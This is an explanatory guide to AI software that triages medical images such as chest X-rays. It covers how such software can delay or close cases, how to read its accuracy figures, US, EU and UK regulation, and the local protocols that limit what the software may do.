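# Preventing automated image analysis from lowering clinical urgency or closing cases without review

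## How an image reaches review and how software can lower its urgency

Hospitals and screening programmes use software that analyses medical images and scores them for signs of disease. Triage software, which US regulation calls computer-aided triage and notification (CADt), uses the scores to alert clinicians or to change the order in which they read images. Other products label an examination normal or write a report for it. Such tools exist for chest radiography, breast screening, diabetic eye screening, cervical cytology and skin cancer referral. A large share of examinations in these fields show nothing important, so software could save the most reading time on normal results. Errors in normal results are also the hardest to notice, because a normal result seldom prompts anyone to look again.

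An examination is AI-positive if the software flags it as suspicious and AI-negative if it does not, regardless of the patient's actual condition. An AI-negative result can do harm by causing a downgrade, which is any change that gives the examination a later reading time, a lower urgency or fewer readers than it would have had without the software. It can also do harm by closing the case, which means that a normal report goes out or the patient goes home, and no further reading is due.

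### One chest X-ray, from request to closed case

When a lifelong smoker in England sees a general practitioner (GP) about a cough and weight loss, the GP requests a chest X-ray and states how urgent it is. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes referrers' urgency information as often incomplete, or reduced to ill-defined labels such as "ASAP". *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools that can act even at this stage, by extracting the reason for a request from free-text records and matching it to imaging guidelines. These tools do worse when the request is vague.

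A radiographer then takes the image. Software may help to position the patient or reduce noise in the image, but Chendeb El Rai and colleagues warn that noise reduction can also smooth away a faint lesion. Radiographers can also act as a safeguard at this stage. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English National Health Service (NHS) trusts, they could flag a worrying film immediately, and a few patients had computed tomography (CT) the same day (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

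Without such a flag, the film joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a human reader. Many departments read films in the order they arrive. At the Hamburg university hospital that Baltruschat and colleagues studied, the average time to a report was 80 minutes, but individual films took from 1 to 1,041 minutes. The median for X-rays requested by GPs in England was two days in April 2025. Triage software mostly acts at this point, usually within minutes of the exposure.

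Next a radiologist or reporting radiographer opens the film, perhaps with a software label or heat map beside it, and writes the report or corrects a draft. Sign-off is that person's recorded acceptance of the result after looking at the image. The report goes back to the GP, who must acknowledge it and decide what to do. This patient may still need CT even if the film is normal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, use a lifelong smoker with cough and weight loss as their example of such a case. Software that closes the case on the image alone therefore bypasses both the radiologist's or radiographer's reading of the film and the GP's decision about the patient.

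### Five actions, by rising consequence

What separates the possible actions is how much human reading remains to catch the software's error.

The mildest approach is notification, in which the software sends an alert about a suspicious examination but leaves the queue unchanged, so a missed case gets no alert but keeps its place. In practice, alerts can still change the order in which radiologists read. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department whose radiologists read examinations in order of arrival until alerts for suspected bleeding in the skull began to reach their workstations, after which they read by urgency.

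Reordering the worklist delays some films even if nobody writes a rule to delay them, because radiologists read no faster and each film that moves up pushes others back. Baltruschat and colleagues simulated this with their hospital's own arrival and reporting times. The average time to a report fell from 80 minutes to 36 for a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), but rose from 80 to 114 for normal films. A pneumothorax that the software missed waited among the normal films, so the longest time to a report for that condition grew from 890 minutes to 1,178. Queue rules can limit these delays.

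*Advanced machine learning in action* describes a real example of this from early 2017, in which software screened 347 routine head CT scans and moved 94 of them to urgent. Radiologists reached those 94 in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes for the scans left as routine, and confirmed a bleed in 60 of them. The software's sensitivity was 70%, so about 26 more bleeds must have stayed in the routine queue.

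Some services deliberately delay reports on AI-negative films. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, studied a Singapore polyclinic where radiologists ordinarily report a chest X-ray in about an hour. Under a pilot programme, AI-positive films get a report the same day, while AI-negative films get lower priority but still get a human report by the following day. In the meantime, the doctor may look at an AI-negative film and send the patient home, or ask for an early reading if in doubt. A second doctor checks the later reports and recalls patients where necessary.

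The third action is to show the reader a "normal" label. This can quieten a concern even if the queue does not change and a human still reads every film. One of the Singapore doctors said that knowing the software's sensitivity gave her "mental reassurance". In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) put false "normal" labels on four X-rays that showed lung cancer. Five radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without a label and between 21% and 33% with one, depending on how the experimenters presented it. These percentages come from only four films and five readers, but the effect is large and fits automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence one would otherwise have acted on.

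Labels also change how long people look. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in a Singapore hospital report 1,054 films unaided, then again after a four-week gap with an AI-ordered list, labelled findings and a report-drafting tool. The median time for a normal film fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, though much of that reduction may have come from less typing. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether 12 seconds was enough to find what the software had missed.

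Where two people read each image, as in many breast screening programmes, software can replace one of them. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three products with human first readers on stored X-rays from health checks. All three products detected more suspected cancers than the first readers, but they raised 0.065 to 0.147 false alarms per examination, compared with 0.002 for the first readers. The remaining reader would have many more false alarms to dismiss and no human colleague to catch what they missed.

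Finally, software can close the case through autonomous reporting, in which it issues the result and no human reads the image. An error is then found only if the clinician doubts the result, the patient comes back or an audit happens to select the image. Nash and colleagues' proposed workflow therefore lets clinicians request a radiologist's review. UK rules currently require a human to sign the report, although one product has a European CE mark for reporting normal images autonomously.

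### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show an abnormality that matters, and the software flags 95% of those 100 and leaves 70% of the other 900 unflagged.

| | Abnormality present | No abnormality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-positive | 95 | 270 | 365 |
| AI-negative | 5 | 630 | 635 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal examinations that the software flags, here 95 of 100. Specificity is the share of normal examinations that it does not flag, 630 of 900, or 70%. The positive predictive value is the share of AI-positive examinations that are abnormal, 95 of 365, or 26%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of AI-negative examinations that are normal, 630 of 635, or 99.2%.

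The other 5 of the 635 AI-negative cases were misses, a rate of about 0.8%. Anyone who plans to delay or close AI-negative cases needs this figure. Dividing the same five misses by all 1,000 examinations gives 0.5%, which looks better but includes examinations the AI did not mark negative.

NPV depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the abnormality. If *p* is the prevalence,

NPV = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*].

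If only 20 of the 1,000 films were abnormal, the same software would label 687 films negative, including one abnormal film, for a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.9%. If 700 were abnormal, it would label 245 negative, including 35 abnormal films, for an NPV of 86%. A very high NPV is therefore weak evidence of good performance where disease is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, even a program that labelled every film normal would have an NPV of 98%.

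Published results differ in this way. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) found that software flagged 62 of 64 abnormal films and passed 346 of 458 normal ones, for an NPV of 99.4%. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested a product on 1,670 films from two Dutch hospitals, 71% of which were abnormal. Sensitivity was 95%, close to the 97% in Kumar's study, but the NPV was only 81%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the Dutch NPV would have been about 99% if 12% of the films had been abnormal, as in Kumar's study.

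NPV also depends on how a study defines "abnormal". Of the 60 abnormal Dutch films that the software passed as normal, 45 had findings that the study's radiologists judged clinically irrelevant, a category that included medical devices. An NPV is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which patients it came from and what counted as a miss.

### The operating point

Most of these products compute a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which a film counts as AI-positive. Lowering the threshold flags more films, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

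Schalekamp and colleagues ran the same 1,670 films at two settings. At the vendor's default, the software classed 753 as normal, and 28 of those (3.7%) had urgent findings. At a more cautious setting, it classed 314 as normal, and 4 of those (1.3%) had urgent findings. Neither setting classed any of the 19 critical cases, such as pneumothorax, as normal. The four misses at the more cautious setting varied in seriousness. One was a mass at the root of the lung that CT confirmed, and another was a nodule that CT had shown to be a stable lymph node. The more cautious setting also lowered the potential cut in reporting work from 36% to 15%.

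The vendor had designed the default threshold to find abnormalities, not to certify that a film has none. A threshold that works well for alerts may be wrong for closing cases. Defaults can also fit a local population poorly. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, lowering the threshold raised sensitivity for fluid around the lungs in outpatients from 46.8% to 87.2%. The Singapore polyclinic lowered its threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 before it let doctors act on AI-negative films, and reached a sensitivity of 93.2%.

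Limited money and testing capacity, however, are reasons to raise the threshold. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a tuberculosis project in the Philippines, where a higher threshold would have raised the share of laboratory tests saved from 25% to 42%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10%. The miss rates are estimates, because most people with an AI-negative film never had the laboratory test. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many missed patients a service will accept for a given saving, which is a clinical decision, whoever adjusts the setting.

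### Harm with the software and harm without it

Patients already come to harm in departments where humans read every image. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK waiting more than 30 days for a report, and a 30% shortfall of radiologists. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that long runs of normal films may also make readers more likely to stop looking too early.

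LungIMPACT shows lung cancers missed by human reporters, by software and by both. From its 93,326 X-rays, Woznitza and colleagues traced 558 people who were diagnosed with lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days for the 450 people whose X-rays were abnormal according to both the human report and the software. It was 106 days for the 53 whose X-rays only the software had flagged, and 50 days for the 22 whose X-rays only the human report had called abnormal. For the remaining 33, both results were normal and the median was 177 days.

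If the hospitals had closed every AI-negative film unread, those 22 patients would have lost the abnormal report that may have started their investigation. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier if every AI-positive film with a normal report had been given a second look. How many is uncertain, because "abnormal" covered any finding, so a flag for an enlarged heart counted, and the investigators knew of only a few definite errors by readers. The readers could see the software's output throughout, so the figures don't compare unaided readers with software. For the 22, a reader reported an abnormality even though a normal software result was available.

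The same trial weakens a common argument for software triage, that faster reports mean earlier treatment. Prioritising AI-positive films cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the reports still came too late to change what followed, at hospitals short of capacity for immediate reporting and later tests. In a smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers reported films immediately and sent patients straight to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Faster reporting therefore helps mostly where patients can move promptly to the next step. A hospital whose films wait a month for a report has a stronger case for taking some risk with AI-negative results than one that reports in two days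 and then makes patients wait for a scanner.

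## What regulators allow the software to do

Device regulators decide what purposes a manufacturer may sell software for, but they mostly do not decide how a hospital runs its worklist. Other laws, on radiation or screening, may determine whether an image can go unread. A product can therefore be on sale for a purpose that a given hospital is not allowed to use it for. The rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are fairly clear about alerts and autonomous reporting. They are much less clear about delaying cases the AI marks as negative, so many hospitals will have to make their own judgement about that.

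### United States: triage alongside ordinary reading

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a legal category for triage software in February 2018, when it authorised ContaCT, a stroke product from Viz.ai. It used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. Later products of that type can take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows before sale that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

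The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the definition of triage software to the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 892.2080). The software notifies a designated list of clinicians that time-sensitive images are ready for review. It does not mark or highlight any part of the image or remove cases from a reading queue. It works in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". This protects patients whose images the software does not flag, because someone still reads their images in the ordinary way.

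The definition allows software to reorder the worklist. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these devices covers software that "identifies or prioritizes" images for review. In a separate order on detection software, the FDA (2020) wrote that a product that suggests a sequence for the worklist is probably triage software too.

Manufacturers must also meet special controls, which are conditions that the FDA attaches to a type of moderate-risk (Class II) device. Under the design controls, a manufacturer has to:

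- describe its algorithms, including their inputs, outputs, limitations and effect on patient care;
- test the software by a protocol fixed in advance and show that it provides effective triage;
- include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or images from different equipment, to give a usable estimate for each;
- test the software on its own, without a reader, and document its hazards.

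The labelling controls require the manufacturer to tell buyers which patients and users the product is for, what training and equipment it needs, and when it may fail. The label must also summarise the test results with their statistical uncertainty.

These controls bind the manufacturer, and most of them concern patients whom the software moves up the queue. The regulation's example of effective triage is that prioritised images are reviewed sooner. The controls don't require the manufacturer to measure how much longer other patients wait, and they don't set a maximum wait. A hospital can, however, use the required accuracy figures to estimate how many abnormal cases on its own list the software will fail to flag.

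### The reasoning behind the ContaCT authorisation

ContaCT analyses CT angiograms (scans of the brain's arteries) for a blocked large vessel. If it suspects one, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, the software had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6% in the company's test on 300 stored scans. In 44 correctly flagged cases with a recorded time, specialists were alerted after a mean of 7 minutes with the software and 59 minutes without it. This comparison excluded patients whose blockage the software missed.

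The FDA named five risks to health:

- The software may fail to prioritise an image with a positive finding, so that the patient's care is wrong or late.
- Alerts may push back the review of other patients' images.
- A hospital may use the software on the wrong patients or with incompatible scanners or settings.
- The software may break down and give no result, a late result or a wrong one.
- Clinicians may treat its output as a reading of the image or as an aid to diagnosis.

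The FDA classed all five as minor because the device ran alongside usual care. At a sensitivity of 87.8%, the software misses about one in eight patients with a blocked vessel. It sends no alert for these patients, leaving the ordinary workflow to find them as it would have without the software. The FDA concluded that they face no added risk compared with standard care.

The reasoning is sound for an alert that does not change the reading order. It is weaker when the software reorders the queue and patients whose findings it missed wait longer, as in Baltruschat and colleagues' simulation. The FDA recognised this danger in its second risk, but against it cites the same testing and labelling controls, which include no rule about the queue.

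### Why sorting AI-negative cases to the bottom may leave the cleared use

Some manufacturers say their software does not change the reading queue. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which the FDA cleared in November 2021, checks adult chest X-rays for pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). On the worklist, it either flags a film or leaves a blank. According to the clearance summary, the software "does not alter the order or remove cases from the reading queue". Radiologists may group the flagged films and read them first. Unflagged films go to routine review, which the summary describes as the current standard of care.

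21 CFR 892.2080 does not explicitly forbid a hospital from configuring its worklist so that every unflagged film drops to the bottom, but there are good reasons to think that doing so falls outside the cleared use. Standard care is supposed to remain the default for every case, and moving a film to the back of the queue because of a software result departs from that default. The manufacturer also tested whether the product could flag pneumothorax and effusion, not whether an unflagged film is safe to delay. A film showing a lung tumour but neither of those conditions should go unflagged even when the software works perfectly. The software also misses some cases of the conditions it looks for. Its sensitivity for pneumothorax was 88.9% in the main clinical test, so about one in nine films with a pneumothorax would carry no flag.

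Sending films the software did not flag to the bottom of the list can delay them more than moving flagged films forward does, especially when the list is long or never empties. It can put them behind films the software couldn't analyse and routine films that arrived days later, and it can override a referrer's request for urgency. When a radiologist pulls a flagged film forward, the rest stay in their previous order. Unflagged films still come last if radiologists read all the flagged ones first, and the FDA clearly accepted that alerts would push some patients back. On a short list that clears every few hours, the two arrangements may hardly differ.

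Other clearances describe prioritisation more explicitly. A mammography product in Innolitics' collection is cleared to prioritise screening mammograms "within the standard-of-care worklist" by flagging suspicious ones, but this only permits it to bring flagged examinations forward. A hospital therefore has to read each product's indications for use, because two products under the same regulation can be cleared for different kinds of prioritisation.

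The FDA regulates products, and US clinicians have considerable freedom to use a cleared device in ways the FDA did not clear. A hospital that does so is therefore not automatically breaking the law, but the FDA has not reviewed evidence for that use. The American College of Radiology (2026), the professional body for US radiologists, has warned that vague descriptions of a product's intended users can encourage uses that go beyond ordinary medical discretion and change the device's risks.

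The last three of the five actions fall outside the triage category. A "normal" label that helps a radiologist interpret the film is an aid to diagnosis, the subject of the fifth ContaCT risk, and needs clearance under a different regulation. 21 CFR 892.2070 covers detection software, which marks suspicious areas for the reader. That section excludes use for triage and use in place of a qualified radiologist's review. Neither the triage category nor the detection category therefore gives a hospital a basis for dropping a reader or closing a case unread.

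### The petition to end premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of device from 510(k) review, including triage software. The FDA (2025) published the terms for comment that December. A company that already had one triage clearance could have marketed further triage products without a new review, provided it kept to the existing special controls, monitored its products after sale, and met new requirements on transparency and user training. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*).

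Harrison.ai's main argument was that there are too few radiologists to read scans. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post published after the denial, the company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists in about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. Chest X-rays taken at night or during a surge may go unread for a long time, and the company argues that software covering more than 100 findings would help physicians catch disease earlier. Harrison.ai had a commercial interest in the outcome, but delay does harm patients, and a slow regulator can add to it. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition also argued that the special controls for detection and diagnosis software were largely the same, so a company that had met one set had shown it could meet another. For triage software,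 whose controls differ, the petition would have required an earlier triage clearance.

Most of the 45 or more comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), argued that radiology software can miss findings, delay diagnoses or triage patients inappropriately without visibly malfunctioning. It also objected that success with one product is poor evidence that the next will work. A model that works on mammograms may not work on lung nodules, and a model validated at one hospital may do worse at another. RSNA considered monitoring after sale too undeveloped to replace review before sale.

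The American College of Radiology took a more conditional position. It listed the changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition, including public summaries of each product's performance and mandatory participation in an independent national registry. It also reported that its members feared hospitals would have to take on safety checks without being paid for them. Large institutions might manage, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The college added that 510(k) summaries are the main public source on these products' performance and limits. An exempt product would have had no such summary where a hospital could find a disclaimer like Lunit's.

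In its reply, the FDA said that over several years it had put every 510(k) submission under one detection or diagnosis product code on hold, each time for reasons that included deficient performance testing or results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this as proof that experience with one product does not guarantee good evidence for the next, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the FDA demands the wrong evidence. The holds are compatible with either reading, and choosing between them requires the details of the deficiencies. They do count against the petition's premise, though, because companies with earlier clearances were evidently not routinely submitting adequate files.

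The FDA's answer on whether users would notice errors matters more for AI-negative cases. When it considers an exemption, the FDA asks whether users would readily detect a change that affects safety before it did harm, or whether the change would not materially change the risk. The petition claimed that radiologists would detect such changes by viewing the images or through routine testing. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the FDA's response that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader, the software and the true state of disease agree until the software's output has already contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a physician cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

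A false negative does not even lead to a biopsy. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with false "normal" labels, radiologists missed cancers on films they were looking at, which supports the FDA's position. That position fits poorly with the FDA's own 2020 order on detection software. One commenter had asked for mandatory data collection after sale and for quality assurance at the hospital. The FDA declined, partly because it had received no device reports about such software in ten years. If users cannot easily see an error, a lack of reports is weak evidence that errors are rare.

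Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the FDA considered the exemption against the public interest and beyond its legal power. The agency instead pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, in which it agrees to future updates in advance. New triage products therefore still need individual clearance, but that review does not cover the queue rules each hospital writes for itself.

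### European Union: certified for autonomous reporting, subject to national rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States in radiology by letting companies sell software for autonomous reporting. A medical device needs a CE mark before sale. For software that informs diagnosis, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation classifies such software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Class IIb covers decisions that could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and Class III those that could lead to death or irreversible harm.

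Class IIb is a level of risk and does not in itself mean that software may work alone, since a product that only assists a radiologist can be in the same class. Whether software may be sold for autonomous reporting depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer declares and the notified body assesses. If a hospital uses an alerting product to close cases, no certificate covers that use, whatever the product's class.

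Two certified products are intended for autonomous reporting. Oxipit obtained Class IIb certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it finds normal and leaves the others to radiologists. Vara obtained a Class IIb certificate for organised breast screening in September 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the software can report examinations that it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The company cites seven years of performance monitoring as supporting evidence. The product returns a site to full human reading if performance signals leave set limits.

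Neither certificate obliges a screening programme or hospital to adopt the software, or entitles a hospital to use it against national rules. The Medical Device Regulation leaves the organisation, delivery and funding of health care to national law, including rules on which professionals may use a device. If a country's screening programme requires two human readers, a CE mark does not allow the software to replace one of them. Vara describes its product as available "subject to national guidelines and clinical readiness". The division is also practical, because a notified body assesses whether a product meets the requirements for its stated purpose, while a national programme also has to weigh how many missed cancers it would accept, how it would find them, and what it would tell the people it screens.

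The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include medical software that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires the provider to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

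The Act does not require a human to read every image. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could argue that close monitoring and a working stop procedure are enough for autonomous reporting. Someone at the hospital would still need the authority and information to switch the software off. These duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to that date for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

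### United Kingdom: a person must evaluate every exposure

In the UK, the main legal obstacle to leaving X-rays unread is the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, which cover X-rays, CT, mammography and nuclear medicine. They require the employer, usually an NHS trust or a private provider, to take steps to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each medical exposure. Amendments in 2024 define clinical evaluation as interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, "including the outcome and implications".

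That definition does not itself explicitly require a human, but the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* treats interpretation software as equipment that assists trained and entitled operators. A service may use it to support clinical evaluation, but it "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* also states that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure, and that software cannot legally replace their decisions.

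The official position is therefore that a person must evaluate each exposure, although guidance states this more plainly than the regulations do. An NHS trust would be unwise to rely on any argument a manufacturer might make that the regulations' wording leaves room for software, because the professional bodies read the law as the government does. The British Institute of Radiology advises that AI is only an aid in clinical evaluation and that organisations must maintain human oversight. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* also describes human oversight as an IR(ME)R requirement. Since evaluation means interpretation, a radiologist who signs a batch of software-written normal reports without opening the images would be unlikely to satisfy the rule.

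Northern Ireland has its own regulations from 2018. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging*, the 2024 amendments took effect in England, Wales and Scotland, but Northern Ireland was still reviewing them when the college published its guidance. A service there should check which definitions apply before copying a protocol from elsewhere in the UK.

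The Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces IR(ME)R in England. In June 2026 it published its first formal statement on AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the statement as a high-level account of how existing regulations apply. The CQC does not assess or approve specific technologies, so no supplier can offer CQC approval of its product. The employer must show that its own use of the software is safe and lawful. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has reported strong consensus for significant reform, more monitoring after sale and shared responsibility for AI. Those findings may shape future law, but the current requirement for human evaluation still applies.

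IR(ME)R does not set the order in which radiologists read films. Five English trusts could therefore prioritise AI-positive X-rays in LungIMPACT, where people still reported every film. IR(ME)R also does not forbid trusts from delaying AI-negative films, as long as a qualified person eventually evaluates them. A long delay could still harm patients, and allowing one is subject to local approval.

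### Permitted actions by jurisdiction

The table below covers X-ray, CT and mammography, and lists upward and downward reordering separately because the law treats them differently. The rules differ in other fields. IR(ME)R does not apply to photographs of the retina or skin, or to cervical smears, because none involves ionising radiation. In 2018, the US FDA authorised software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them.

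| Action | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert clinicians and leave the queue unchanged | Yes, with triage clearance | Yes, if the certified purpose includes it | Yes |
| Move AI-positive cases up | Yes, if the product's indications allow it and standard care remains the default | Yes, if the certified purpose includes it | Yes, if a person still evaluates every image |
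| Move AI-negative cases down | Doubtful; probably outside the cleared use of most triage products | Only if the certified purpose includes it and national rules allow it | IR(ME)R does not forbid it if a person still evaluates every image; needs local approval |
| Show the reader a "normal" label | Not under a triage clearance; needs clearance as a reading aid | Yes, if the certified purpose includes it | Yes, as support for the reader |
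| Replace one of two human readers | Not under the triage or detection categories | Only if the certified purpose and the national programme both allow it | IR(ME)R requires one human evaluation; the screening programme decides whether to require a second |
| Close the case with no human reading | Not under the triage or detection categories | ChestLink and Vara have certificates for it; national rules may still forbid it | No |

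## Writing the protocol that limits the software

Regulators leave most queue rules to hospitals, so each hospital needs its own written limits. The authorised protocol is the approved local document that states which actions the software may take, on which cases, and who is responsible for them. Without this protocol, the limits are whatever settings someone chose at installation, and the department's radiologists may not know those settings.

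### The clauses

The protocol should begin with the permitted action and forbid everything else. A department might write: "The software may move an adult's chest X-ray forward in the worklist. It may not move a film back, show the reader a 'normal' label, remove a reader or issue a report." The second sentence is needed because suppliers add functions in updates, and these could otherwise go live without approval. The clause should also list the findings that raise urgency and state how much each one raises it. A suspected pneumothorax may justify an immediate reading, but an enlarged heart usually doesn't.

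The permitted action has to match the manufacturer's intended purpose. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, new in 2026, advises against using triage software as a diagnostic device unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it "off-label". A hospital that chooses off-label use should record the decision and its reasons in this clause, because the practice and its physicians remain liable for the care.

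The protocol next specifies the eligible patients, views and equipment. For example, it might allow only frontal films of people aged 18 or over, requested by their GP and taken on listed machines. Age needs particular care because it is unclear whether 41% of devices are suitable for children, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The college advises hospitals to get the supplier to confirm in writing which patients and uses it has validated the product for.

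Exclusions cover patients whose films the software can analyse but whose care it should not influence, such as people under follow-up for a known cancer. The hospital has to build each exclusion into the routing rules, because writing it in the protocol does not by itself keep images from reaching the software. Routing rules usually select images by the patient's age, the body part and the view recorded in the image file's header. The American College of Radiology wants practices to keep these rules on file with the inclusion and exclusion criteria.

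The protocol should state the operating point and the software version as exact numbers in the same clause, because a threshold that suits one version may not suit the next. It should also name the person who may change them. The versions of the scanners and image-processing software matter too. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system, not to the AI, tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all studies. The site restored normal rates by setting a new threshold for the upgraded system. Staff would probably notice a rise that large, but an upgrade that lowered the scores would produce more AI-negative cases and fewer flagged ones, which might look like an improvement.

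Since October 2024, IR(ME)R has required UK hospitals to record part of this in an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory includes the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the product and the current version. The protocol should refer to that inventory so that the two stay consistent.

One named person should own the protocol. A radiologist or reporting radiographer with authority to switch the software off is a better choice than a project manager, who may leave when the project ends. The approvers should include the clinical director of radiology, a clinician from the referring pathway, and people from medical physics, IT and clinical safety. The American College of Radiology requires at least one member of the governing group to be a "qualified end-user", someone able to interpret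 the images without the software. It also keeps the clinician who proposes a product out of the group that decides on it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) has working group members declare conflicts of interest at the start and throughout the project.

The last clauses set a review date and the conditions for suspension. A year is a reasonable maximum between reviews, but any change in the software, the scanners, the referral criteria or the mix of patients should prompt an earlier one. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments with an immediate and significant safety concern to stop using the product until a remedy is available. The protocol should therefore name who can suspend the software at night or at a weekend without waiting for a committee. The signals that should prompt suspension belong under monitoring.

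### Which signal takes precedence

A film can attract several signals at once. The GP may have marked it urgent, the cancer pathway may set its own deadline, the radiographer may have noticed a mass, and the software may have flagged nothing. The safest way to settle such conflicts is to let the highest urgency win:

urgency = max(referrer's level, pathway's level, any level staff have set since, software's level).

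An AI-positive result enters the formula at the level the protocol assigns to the finding. A negative or missing AI result contributes nothing. If routine is 1, urgent is 2 and immediate is 3, an urgent request with an AI-negative film stays at 2, and a routine request rises to 3 if the AI flags a suspected pneumothorax.

If an urgency level is wrong, for example because a GP ticked the wrong box, a clinician may lower it, provided they record their name and reason. Once a qualified person has read the film, their report takes precedence over the software's result, although some disagreements need a second look. A normal report completes the reading of the film but does not cancel a referral based on symptoms.

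The referrer's urgency level sets a minimum because the software analyses only the image, whereas the GP has heard the history, examined the patient and perhaps seen the patient deteriorate over several visits. The history affects how much risk remains after an AI-negative result. In LungIMPACT, the software called 503 of the 558 films from people with lung cancer abnormal, or 90%, though any abnormality counted. Suppose it also calls 70% of films from people without cancer normal, and is equally accurate in patients who cough blood and those who only have a cough. An AI-negative result then divides the odds of cancer by seven in both groups (0.70 ÷ 0.10). If lung cancer is present in 3% of patients who cough blood, their remaining risk is about 1 in 230. If it is present in 0.5% of those who only have a cough, theirs is about 1 in 1,400, roughly a sixth as high.

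Human readers face part of the same problem, since some tumours do not show on a chest X-ray. NHS Scotland's *Lung Cancer* referral guidance notes that a normal X-ray does not exclude the disease.

If referrers mark most requests urgent, this minimum leaves patients with serious disease waiting behind patients whose GPs were merely cautious. Baltruschat and colleagues' description of vague labels such as "ASAP" suggests that this happens. The remedy is a request form with a short list of symptoms that each set a defined urgency level. Letting the software overrule referrers would not stop them from writing vague labels, and the software would discard accurate labels too.

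### Upgrade-only or conditional downgrade

The formula above is an upgrade-only rule, which lets the software raise urgency but never lower it below the level that a clinician or the standard pathway set. The alternative is a conditional rule, which lets the software lower urgency in specified circumstances. It might apply only to adults with a routine request, no worrying symptom, no previous cancer and a score well below the ordinary threshold, and might require a person to read the image within a fixed time.

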